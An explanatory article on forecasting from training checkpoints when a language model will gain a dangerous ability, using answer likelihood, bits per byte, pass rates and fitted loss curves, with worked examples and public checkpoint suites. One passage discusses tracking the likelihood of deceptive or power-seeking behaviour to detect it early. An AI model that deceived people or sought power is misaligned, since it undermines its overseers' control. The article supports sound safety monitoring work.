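# Tracking answer likelihood during a training run as an early warning of dangerous capabilities

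## What is measured during a training run, and what counts as a warning?

Tracking answer likelihood is a way to monitor what a language model, a neural network that predicts text, is learning during training. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, gives each copy a set of tasks with their correct answers, and records how much probability the copy assigns to those answers. If that probability rises steadily on tasks the model still fails, the developer might be able to use the trend to predict when the model will start to pass them. The proposed safety use is to track tasks that represent a dangerous ability, such as writing working attack code, so that a good forecast would warn the developer before the model gains that ability. Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary test questions and openly released models, and it is unclear how far it applies to dangerous abilities.

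### Runs, stages and checkpoints

A training run is the continuous training of one model from random starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to its final weights. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the next token at every position in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at some step, which the developer can load and test like any other model.

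Most large training runs now have several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents its stages in unusual detail. In pretraining, the models are trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. Mid-training then uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, with a lot of mathematics, code and question-answering, and is followed by a shorter stage on long documents. Finally, post-training teaches the models to follow instructions and to reason at length, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and trial and error with rewards.

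*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining took 90 to 95 percent of the computation for the previous generation, OLMo 2, and that the learning rate fell to zero during mid-training. This decay tends to raise scores, and the better data used in mid-training can raise them further. *How2Everything* (2026) reports that the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 10.4 on a test of writing how-to instructions at the end of pretraining and 22.3 after mid-training.

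### Answer likelihood, bits per byte and pass rate

Write *x* for a question and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ for the tokens of a fixed correct answer. The answer likelihood is the probability of the whole answer given the question, which is a product over its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. The evaluator joins the question and answer into one string, runs the model on it once without generating any text, and records the probability of each answer token given all the tokens before it. In practice, the software adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product quickly becomes too small to represent accurately.

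Long answers have lower likelihoods than short ones simply because more factors enter the product, and different models cut the same text into different tokens. Bits per byte adjusts for both. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, apply it to the correct answers of 30 benchmarks. With *B*(*y*) for the length of the answer in bytes (one byte per plain English letter),

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(y \mid x)}{B(y)}$$

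Lower is better, and zero would mean that the model is certain of the answer.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer is "Canberra", which is 8 bytes long and which the model splits into "Can" and "berra". An early checkpoint gives "Can" a probability of 0.02 and "berra" a probability of 0.5 after "Can", so the answer likelihood is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. That is 6.64 bits, or 0.83 bits per byte. A later checkpoint gives probabilities of 0.10 and 0.80, which raises the likelihood to 0.08 and lowers bits per byte to 0.46.

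A pass-fail test scores only what the model writes. If "Sydney" is the model's top choice at both checkpoints, a test that takes that choice records zero both times and misses an eightfold rise in the correct answer's likelihood. Pass rate, the share of a model's sampled attempts that succeed, is less crude. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for pretraining checkpoints by drawing eight attempts per question. With eight attempts, though, the early checkpoint in the Canberra example would still show no successes 92 percent of the time, and the later one about half the time.

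For a one-word answer, likelihood and expected pass rate are almost the same, but for long answers they can differ widely. A 200-token program in which every token has probability 0.9 has a likelihood below one in a billion, yet the model may pass often because many other programs also work. The developer therefore needs a likelihood-to-success map, a curve fitted to earlier results that converts an answer's likelihood into an expected pass rate. Much of the difficulty in forecasting is getting this curve right.

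The advantage of bits per byte is clearest on hard tasks. Heineman and colleagues plot both measures along a single run of a model with 1 billion weights on a set of competition mathematics problems. The share of exactly correct answers fluctuates within a couple of percentage points of zero, while bits per byte improves much more smoothly. Ettinger and colleagues use bits per byte on the correct answers to compare small trial models when choosing training data, because these models score no better than chance on many tests. Likelihood also takes less compute to measure, since it needs only one pass per question. Liu and colleagues put the usual test, in which the model writes out its answers, at about an hour per checkpoint for a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model.

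Answer likelihood is narrower than training loss, the average prediction error that every developer already plots. Liu and colleagues note that loss and task results sometimes move in different directions, so a warning about a particular ability needs to be based on answers that depend on that ability. Measuring answer likelihood also requires the model's token probabilities, which the developer has but an outside evaluator often won't, because many commercial interfaces hide them.

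### What a developer needs from a warning

Whoever decides whether to change or pause an expensive run needs to know what will happen and when, so a rising curve alone does not count as a warning.

Developers need to define a crossing point, which is the first moment in the run at which the pass rate reaches a level fixed in advance, such as 20 percent on a named set of tasks. A smoothly rising score has no natural point at which the ability "appears", so a developer who picks the level afterwards can make almost any forecast look right. The definition should also specify how the developer will test the model. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 base model, before any post-training, solves 43.8 percent of the MATH benchmark, while a reasoning model that the same team built from it solves 96.2 percent. The test set-ups differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, but it is large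 enough to show that a pretraining checkpoint's score can badly understate what the finished model can do. This is a reason to set a low crossing level for a dangerous ability, or to give each checkpoint a brief post-training before testing it.

The forecast should be an interval, such as "between 3.0 and 3.6 trillion tokens, with 90 percent confidence." Unlike a single figure such as 3.3 trillion tokens, an interval gives the developer information about the risk that the crossing comes early. Others can also check the stated confidence, because over many such forecasts about nine in ten of the intervals should contain the true crossing point.

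Lead time is how long before the crossing point the alarm sounds, measured in steps, tokens or days. Days are the most useful unit for making decisions, and the OLMo 3 records allow a rough conversion from tokens to days. Pretraining the larger model on 5.5 trillion tokens took 9.5 days on 512 processors and another 35 days on 1,024. If doubling the processors doubled the speed, the full cluster processed roughly 140 billion tokens a day. An alarm one trillion tokens ahead would then have given the team about a week. Mid-training took only a day and a half, including the time to merge and evaluate the results. If an ability appears during mid-training, the team has almost no time to react unless the alarm already sounded during pretraining.

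A false alarm is an alarm in a run that never reaches the crossing point. At the two dollars per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, idling their cluster for a day would cost about $49,000, and the largest commercial runs use far more hardware. False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when the dangerous event is rare. Suppose one run in twenty crosses, and an alarm rule catches that run but also sounds in a tenth of the others. About two of every three alarms will be false. After a few false alarms, people start to ignore them. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces false alarms but shortens the lead time, so a fair report of a forecasting method has to give both figures.

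### Why not test at the end?

Forecasts made during training cannot replace a test of the finished model, because only the test measures the ability itself. The argument for an earlier warning is that the developer can still act on it during the run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI research relies too heavily on repairs after training, and they cite work showing that safety training is so brittle that further training on harmless data can undo it. If a model is on its way to memorizing sensitive text, they write, the developer could adjust the data before the memorization sets in. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous skill. Halfway through a run, the developer can still remove the material that teaches it, stop early, or arrange tighter security for the weights. By the time of the final test, the model has the skill, and so do some earlier checkpoints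 that the developer has stored unguarded. The argument seems sound, but the essay's examples of mid-course correction are memorization and social bias, and it reports no case in which a forecast prevented a dangerous ability.

### Trends within a run and trends across models

A developer can make a forecast by extending one of two kinds of trend. A within-run trend follows a single model during training. For example, the developer can plot bits per byte at the checkpoints from the first third of the run and continue the curve. An across-model trend follows a family of separately trained models, usually of increasing size. The developer trains several small models to completion, plots their results against the computation each one used, and extends the curve to the planned model.

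The across-model forecast gives more warning because it is ready before the expensive run begins, but it assumes that the large model will behave like smaller related models. The within-run forecast can start only once the run is under way, but it is based on the model itself, with its own data and random initialization. Biderman and colleagues cite an earlier study of memorization in which a run's intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorize. This supports using within-run trends, though memorizing a passage differs from acquiring a skill, and according to the essay, the study found its own method insufficient.

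### The public checkpoint suites

Companies rarely publish checkpoints from their training runs. Outsiders can test these ideas only because a few groups have released checkpoint suites, which are collections of many checkpoints from one or more runs.

The oldest suite still in wide use is Pythia, from Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues' *Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling* (2023). It has eight sizes, each trained once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The team saved every model at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps. All the models read their data in the same order, which makes the sizes unusually easy to compare. However, the suite is old and small. Each run covers only 300 billion tokens, without a late stage of selected data, and *What do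 Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out the sizes below 410 million weights because they performed too poorly to be useful. The original release also has only one run for each size and dataset, so researchers cannot use it to tell how much of a curve is due to chance.

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are closer to commercial practice because they were trained on trillions of tokens and had a separate mid-training stage. Their checkpoints are also closely spaced. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from the end of OLMo 3's pretraining that are a thousand steps, or about 4 billion tokens, apart. For OLMo 2, however, Walsh and colleagues repeated mid-training three or four times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, so no single run leads to the released model.

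*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller models but repeats each training run. It covers 25 data mixtures at 14 model sizes, up to 1 billion weights, with three seeds for each combination. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. This makes 1,050 models, but all three seeds run to the end only at the largest size. At the other sizes, the second and third seeds stop at a quarter of the planned computation. Heineman and colleagues added 20 more runs at the 1-billion size, half varying the starting weights and half varying the data order.

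Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has the largest model of the five suites. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, which let them extend the run from a planned 9 trillion tokens to 15 trillion. That extension alone could have falsified a forecast that an ability would appear "after the end of training". At 13.5 trillion tokens they began to lower the learning rate and also switched to higher-quality data, so it is impossible to separate the two effects using this run alone.

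| Suite | Model sizes (weights) | Tokens per run | Checkpoints | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per run | None in the original release |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | About 4 to 6.6 trillion | Thousands in all | Mid-training only |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion | From every stage | Mid-training only, at 32 billion |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | Up to 100 billion | More than 30,000 in all | Three seeds, complete only at 1 billion |
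| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | From both sizes | None |

No suite combines large models with repeated full runs. Some tasks are also too hard for the available models. On a set of programming-contest problems, the smaller OLMo 3 base model solves 1.4 percent and the larger solves 2.0 percent. Tasks this hard can expose false alarms, since the run never reaches a serious crossing point, but they cannot show whether a true alarm would have come in time. Testing that requires easier tasks that these models do learn, and those tasks least resemble a dangerous capability.

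## Why can the likelihood of an answer rise while the model still fails?

### The arithmetic of a long answer

A pass-fail test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, whereas the likelihood of the answer improves whenever any one of its tokens becomes more probable. Suppose a correct answer has 50 tokens, and a checkpoint gives each of them the same probability *p* once the earlier ones are in place. The model then writes the whole answer with probability *p*⁵⁰. Four successive checkpoints might look like this:

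| Checkpoint | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer | Bits for the whole answer | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.000014 | 16.1 | About 70,000 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 7.6 | About 190 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.7 | Fewer than 2 |

The largest improvement in likelihood comes between the first two checkpoints, when the answer becomes about 360 times more probable, but a developer who samples 100 attempts at each checkpoint will probably see no successes. Between the last two checkpoints the answer becomes only about 8 times more probable, but the pass rate rises from 8 to 61 percent. If the developer sets the crossing point at a pass rate of 20 percent, the model reaches it when *p* is about 0.968.

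This arithmetic leaves out several things. First, other answers may also pass, as in the earlier example of the 200-token program. If *C* is the set of all answers that would pass and *y*\* is the one the developer tracks, then

$$\text{pass rate} = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x) \;\geq\; P(y^{*} \mid x)$$

The likelihood of the tracked answer is only a lower limit on the pass rate, because the model can also pass with other correct answers. The gap between the likelihood and the pass rate can change during training. A model that comes to prefer a different correct method may pass more often while the tracked answer becomes less likely.

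Tokens also differ in difficulty. Suppose 48 of the 50 tokens are routine and have probability 0.99, while the two that carry the solution have probability 0.10. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.006, close to that of checkpoint 2. Perfecting the routine tokens would raise it only to 0.01. Bits per byte would barely distinguish this model from one that is improving evenly. Real training is uneven in roughly this way. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. At any given level of overall prediction error, a particular subset of tokens accounted for most of the improvement, while the rest stagnated or got worse for a while.

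Finally, the table assumes that the model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Many tests instead have the model write its most probable token every time. Under that rule, checkpoint 1 would already write the whole answer correctly, because no other token can have a probability above 0.20. Success on a single question then depends on a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest formal version, in which the test records 1 if an underlying score exceeds a fixed value and 0 otherwise. The score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale, but the recorded result jumps. Over a whole benchmark, the jump is sharp only if many questions pass their thresholds at about the same time.

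### Are sudden gains only an effect of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models scored no better than chance and larger ones scored well above it, and called such abilities emergent. In response, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that for a given set of model outputs, the sudden gain comes from the researcher's choice of metric.

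Three-digit addition is the standard example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, OpenAI's GPT-3 seemed to learn it abruptly at 13 billion weights and Google's LaMDA at 68 billion. But the test gave no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When Stanford researchers gave partial credit for correct digits, the scores improved gradually with size.

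Metrics that give partial credit can score a badly wrong answer well. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) considers the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that writes 2724 has only one digit wrong, so it scores well on the number of edits needed, but it is off by 7,000. Jason Wei similarly told Quanta Magazine that in arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Answer likelihood avoids part of this problem because it gives no credit for a near miss, but it can still improve because the easy digits become more probable.

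The harm from a dangerous skill depends on whether the model succeeds, so an early warning should forecast the pass rate. A smoother measure, such as answer likelihood, is useful only if it changes early enough and its changes have a stable relation to later success.

Wei and colleagues had already found that likelihood improves before task scores do. They took six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and measured the prediction error on the correct answers alongside the usual scores. On the three tasks that required written answers, the smaller LaMDA models failed almost every time, even as their prediction error on the correct answers improved. The error curve also bent at about the size where the models began to succeed, so likelihood did not improve at a perfectly steady rate.

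These trends all compare different models. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) observed the same effect within single training runs. He trained six small networks, with 405,000 to 151 million weights, on eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint between its first and last values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 percent. If accuracy reached 50 percent at step 6,000, for example, the log-probability passed its midpoint between steps 400 and 2,000. Accuracy at the midpoint was typically between 0 and 15 percent. On the harder tasks, it was between 30 and 65 percent once the log-probability had covered three quarters of the distance from its first value to its last.

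Nobody can locate the midpoint until the run is over, because it depends on the final value, so this apparently long lead time can be measured only afterward. Some of the early gain may also have little to do with the skill. Billa's networks choose among 41 characters. If a network starts with equal probabilities and learns only that the answer to an addition problem is made of digits, the probability it gives each correct digit rises from 1 in 41 to about 1 in 10. On a logarithmic scale, that is 38 percent of the way to certainty, even though the network hasn't learned to add.

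The choice of metric explains only some sudden gains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, notes that some sharp changes also appear in continuous measures during single runs. A smoother score would not remove those jumps.

### From likelihood to accuracy on a multiple-choice question

The product of probabilities over many tokens cannot explain sudden gains on multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter. Accuracy on these tests is hard to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong choices. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces this effect through the calculation that turns likelihood into accuracy.

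The evaluator starts with the log-likelihood of the correct choice and converts it into an ordinary probability. At this stage the model is still dividing its probability among every token it could write, most of which are not among the choices. The evaluator next discards everything except the available choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

$$\text{share of correct choice} = \frac{P(\text{correct choice})}{\sum_i P(\text{choice}_i)}$$

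Lastly, the evaluator marks the question as right if the correct choice has the largest share. An invented example shows how the result can move against the likelihood:

| | Correct choice | Strongest wrong choice | Other two choices together | Share of correct choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | Right |
| Later checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 | Wrong |

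The correct choice can become five times more likely while the model goes from right to wrong, if a wrong choice overtakes it. Even the exact probability of the correct choice may not be enough to tell whether the model answers correctly. If that probability is 0.4 on a four-way question, the model is right when the three wrong choices split the rest evenly, but wrong when one of them takes all of the remaining 0.6.

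Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much each step in converting log-likelihood to accuracy weakens the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. They scored five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct choice. Converting log-likelihood to probability doesn't change how the models rank, so rank correlations stayed the same. When the score also took the wrong choices into account, only about 40 percent of questions stayed above 0.75. Converting that score to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The measures followed the same order, from most to least closely tied to compute, in 82 to 90 percent of comparisons across benchmarks and families,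 depending on the type of correlation.

Some of the last drop is unavoidable, because a score that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute smoothly on a single question. The fall from 90 to 40 percent is more informative, because the correct choice's share of the probability is still a continuous measure. Using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, did not restore the lost correlation.

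Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, show another way the Brier score can mislead. On four-choice questions whose correct answers are evenly spread over the letters, a model that always puts all its probability on "A" has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 gets a better score, 0.75, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

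This evidence is relevant to monitoring a single run because several of the families include checkpoints from the same run. For Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, all 13 data points come from one run, so more compute means later in training. But a high correlation over a completed series is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. The study shows which quantity follows training most closely, but leaves open whether anyone can extrapolate the probabilities of individual wrong choices. Those probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct choice, yet they vary by several orders of magnitude even when the correct choice's probability is the same.

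### Opposite trends inside one average

Developers usually average scores over a whole benchmark, and the average can stay flat even when scores on different groups of questions change a lot. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each group with a continuous measure based on the correct choice's share of the probability the model gave to all the choices.

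On the hardest questions, performance followed a U-shaped curve as compute increased, getting worse and then improving. On the easiest, it improved, got worse, and then improved again and kept improving. The two patterns roughly cancelled out among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed nearly flat. It rose sharply once performance was improving on both groups of questions. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six datasets and used the separate trends to forecast the rise.

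One of their hard questions suggests why a model might get worse before it gets better. It asks which way heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct answer (cold to hot without external energy) an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the opposite direction (hot to cold without external energy), which seems to be the answer if the question is read without "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but still overlooks "doesn't" can do worse than one that guesses.

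However, the way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They defined difficulty by the scores of models below the size at which accuracy takes off. The "hard" group therefore includes some questions on which those models did badly by chance, and the "easy" group includes some on which they did well by chance. Larger models played no part in the sorting, so their scores in both groups would tend to drift back towards the average, starting at about the same point as the reported turn. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would be a cleaner test.

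The 56 models also differ in their data and design, so the result does not show that a single training run would follow the same curves. But it is a reason for developers to plot likelihood for each question or group of questions, because a flat average on a set of hacking tasks, for example, could hide steady progress on the tasks that matter most.

### Can a rising likelihood serve as a warning?

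On seven BIG-Bench tasks, scores turned sharply upward as models grew, while the log-likelihood of the correct answers rose smoothly. These results led some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended, to hope that the same would hold for deception or power-seeking. A developer could then write down examples of the behaviour, track their likelihood, and detect the danger before any model acted that way. After criticism, the proposal was reduced to the claim that the direction of the trend might indicate whether a behaviour would appear, but not when.

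The likelihoods of right and wrong answers can rise together. A model that is getting better at writing coherent dialogue will assign higher probability to both deceptive and honest dialogues. Wei and colleagues observed this on three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect choices rose together, and they separated only at about the size where accuracy began to climb.

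The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong choices can both rise, even though the probabilities of the choices must add up to one, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model answers questions with two choices by picking one at random and giving it a probability of 0.99. Its average log-probability is −3.3 bits for both the right and the wrong choice. If training only makes the model less confident, so that it gives each choice 0.5, both averages rise to −1 bit while its accuracy stays at chance.

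This objection has a reasonable answer, which is to track the gap between right and wrong answers. For a correct answer *y*⁺ and a carefully matched wrong answer *y*⁻, the gap in bits is

$$m = \log_2 P(y^{+} \mid x) - \log_2 P(y^{-} \mid x)$$

For example, *y*⁺ could be a working program and *y*⁻ the same program with one fatal error. Suppose their log-likelihoods are −60 and −58 bits at one checkpoint and −45 and −43 at the next. The working program has become more than 30,000 times more probable, but the gap is still −2 bits, so the broken version is still four times as likely. If the next pair of values is −40 and −45, the gap becomes 5 bits and the working version is now more likely. General gains in fluency largely cancel out of the gap, so it is a closer measure of the skill itself. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses a similar comparison for grammar. At the start of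 training, an OPT model showed no gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

To track the gap between the likelihoods of correct and wrong answers, the developer has to choose the wrong answers, and for an open-ended task no short list can cover every way to fail. The gap may also open late. Du and colleagues point out that in the OPT checkpoints, the model's predictions of wrong options also improved during training and diverged from its predictions of correct options only at the end. The gap is more meaningful than the likelihood of the correct answer alone, but it may give less advance warning. The ARC Challenge results also suggest that a trend involving wrong answers will be harder to extrapolate.

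The other objection is that a smooth rise in likelihood doesn't reveal the level at which the model begins to succeed. The hopeful argument relied on tasks where scores had jumped, without showing that likelihood behaved differently on tasks where scores stayed flat. Du and colleagues report that Xia and colleagues found the likelihood of correct options improved smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. If so, a developer can't use smooth improvement alone to identify which tasks the model is about to learn.

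Defenders of the idea replied that the likelihood at which a model starts to succeed should depend on things a forecaster can examine, such as the length of the answer, the definition of success and the spread of the model's probabilities. They proposed a blind test in which someone predicts the scores of larger models using only the likelihoods from smaller ones. In the 50-token example, this level can be calculated because every token is equally hard and only one answer counts. Neither condition holds on real tasks. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use their likelihood curves to predict the scale at which an ability would emerge, and the essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) also notes that nobody knows how to predict that point. To predict from a rising likelihood when a capability will appear, a developer needs to know how likelihood relates to success, and that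 relationship must still hold later in the run.

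## How is the crossing point forecast from an unfinished run?

To forecast a crossing point, the developer combines two curves. The first shows how the likelihood of the reference answers has improved as the model trained on more tokens, and the developer extends it past the latest checkpoint. The second is the likelihood-to-success map, which converts the extended likelihood into an expected pass rate. Researchers have tested the main parts of this procedure, but mostly by predicting one model's results from those of other models, rather than predicting the rest of a run from its beginning.

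### From checkpoints to an alarm

Before the run starts, the developer chooses the tasks, writes the reference answers and fixes the crossing level. The level should be absolute, such as a 5 percent pass rate. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) first defined an ability's arrival as the point where a run reaches half of its own maximum score, but switched to absolute criteria after an outlier late in one run broke that definition.

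The developer also has to decide how many attempts the model gets. Pass-at-*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If only one answer counts and the model writes it with probability *p*, the formula is simple, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for image labels:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts has a pass-at-1 of 0.05 percent but a pass-at-100 of about 5 percent. Pass-at-100 is more relevant for some kinds of misuse, because someone who can test each piece of attack code needs only one that works.

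During the run, the developer records the answer likelihood at each checkpoint. The developer drops the earliest checkpoints, which are a poor guide to the later trend because the model is still learning which words are common. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) discarded the first 10 percent of each run when fitting its map, and averaged neighbouring checkpoints to smooth the rest. The developer should choose the cut-off in advance, because moving it can alter the forecast.

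The next step is to fit a curve to the remaining checkpoints:

$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here *L* is the loss per answer token, the average negative log-probability, in nats (units based on natural logarithms; one nat is 1.44 bits). *D* is the number of training tokens so far. *E* is the floor, the loss that the run would approach if it went on forever. *B* sets the size of the gap above the floor, and *β* sets how fast it closes. With *β* = 0.5, the gap halves each time the number of tokens quadruples.

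This is the single-run version of a formula that researchers often use to compare models, which also has a term for the number of weights, *N*:

$$L(N, D) = E_{\infty} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Bhagia and colleagues found that this formula closely fitted the loss on correct benchmark answers in their small models. The model size *N* is fixed within a run, so its term becomes part of the floor. A smaller model's floor should be higher, so a developer can't simply reuse it for a larger model. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula to the ends of completed runs, after the learning rate had decayed, and checkpoints from the middle of a run may not follow the same curve.

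The developer then applies the likelihood-to-success map to the extended curve and finds where the predicted pass rate first reaches the crossing level. Converting each question's loss separately and then averaging the pass rates is safer than averaging the losses first. For example, if two questions each have only one acceptable answer and total losses of 0 and 10 nats, their pass rates are 100 percent and close to zero, which average to about 50 percent. Averaging the losses first gives 5 nats, which converts to a pass rate of 0.7 percent.

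To get an interval, the developer repeats the calculation with many sets of curve parameters that are plausible given the checkpoints. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) drew 100,000 such sets and used the 5th to 95th percentiles of the resulting forecasts. Resampling the data and refitting gave similar intervals. The parameters of the map have to vary too, or the interval will be too narrow.

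Finally, the developer needs a rule for when to sound the alarm. The alarm could sound when the forecast, recalculated at every checkpoint, gives at least a 10 percent chance of a crossing before the planned end of the run. If the team needs a week to respond, the alarm should also sound whenever a crossing within the next week is that likely. The developer also has to test the rule on runs that never reach the crossing point, to see how often it gives a false alarm.

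### A worked example

Suppose the reference answer has 50 tokens, no other answer passes, and the checkpoints follow this curve exactly:

$$L(D) = 0.02 + 0.40 \left( \frac{D}{100 \text{ billion}} \right)^{-0.5}$$

In this case, the pass rate can be calculated from *L*, because the pass rate is the probability of the one acceptable answer, *e* to the power −50*L*.

| Training tokens | Loss per token (nats) | Loss for the answer (nats) | Pass rate | Attempts per success |
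|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.420 | 21.0 | Below one in a billion | 1.3 billion |
| 400 billion | 0.220 | 11.0 | 0.002% | 60,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.146 | 7.3 | 0.07% | 1,500 |
| 4 trillion | 0.083 | 4.2 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 10 trillion | 0.060 | 3.0 | 5.0% | 20 |

A pass rate of 5 percent corresponds to a loss of 3.00 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0599 per token. Subtracting the floor of 0.02 leaves a gap of 0.0399, about a tenth of the 0.40 gap at 100 billion tokens. Since the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training tokens, the run must reach about 100 times as many tokens, or 10 trillion. If the developer had set the level at 5 percent for pass-at-100, the crossing point would be about 0.9 trillion tokens.

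### Why is the floor so hard to estimate?

If the floor in this example is 0.03 and everything else stays the same, the 5 percent crossing moves from 10 trillion tokens to about 18 trillion. If the floor is above 0.06, the run never reaches the crossing point. The forecast is this sensitive because the loss at the crossing point is only slightly above the floor, so a small change in the floor changes the gap between them by a large proportion.

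Early checkpoints contain little information about the floor. At 100 billion tokens, the floor of 0.02 makes up 5 percent of the loss, and at 1 trillion it makes up 14 percent. By the crossing point it is a third. The other parameters can also compensate for a wrong floor. Say that a developer has checkpoints only from 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens, and tries out different floors while adjusting *B* and *β* so that the curve still goes through the values at both ends:

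| Assumed floor | *B* | *β* | Forecast of the 5 percent crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 7 trillion |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 trillion |
| 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 13 trillion |
| 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 21 trillion |

Over the range the developer can see, the other curves stay within 2 percent of the true one. On some tasks, the loss ordinarily varies by almost that much between checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.8 percent of the loss, depending on the benchmark, for the last ten checkpoints of a small model. Many checkpoints together might be enough to tell these curves apart on a steady benchmark, but on a noisy one the developer would have to wait.

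The forecasts also spread much further on the late side than on the early side. A developer who wants the earliest plausible crossing point can assume a floor of zero, which gives 7 trillion tokens here. This is a reasonable precaution, but it will cause false alarms for models that are too small to ever learn the task, because it leaves out the limit set by their size.

### The missing map

On real tasks, unlike in the worked example, the developer has to learn the map from data, but the run provides no successes to learn from until the model first passes. If a model fails all 100 attempts, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence only that its pass rate is below about 3 percent.

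The lack of successes is the main obstacle to forecasting from likelihood, and better curve fitting doesn't remove it. The successes have to come from elsewhere, and three studies from 2024 found them in smaller models, in very large numbers of attempts, and in fine-tuned copies of weak models.

### Borrowing the map from smaller models

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion weights. They used it to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Training the ladder took about 1 percent of the compute used to train the two larger models.

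They predicted each score in two steps. In the first, they fitted the formula for model size and tokens to the ladder's bits per byte on the correct answers, and extended it to the target model. In the second, they converted this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-s(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The four numbers set the curve's height, steepness, midpoint and base. Bhagia and colleagues fitted them using about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder. They also added an invented point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, partly because the small models hadn't begun to do well on some tasks.

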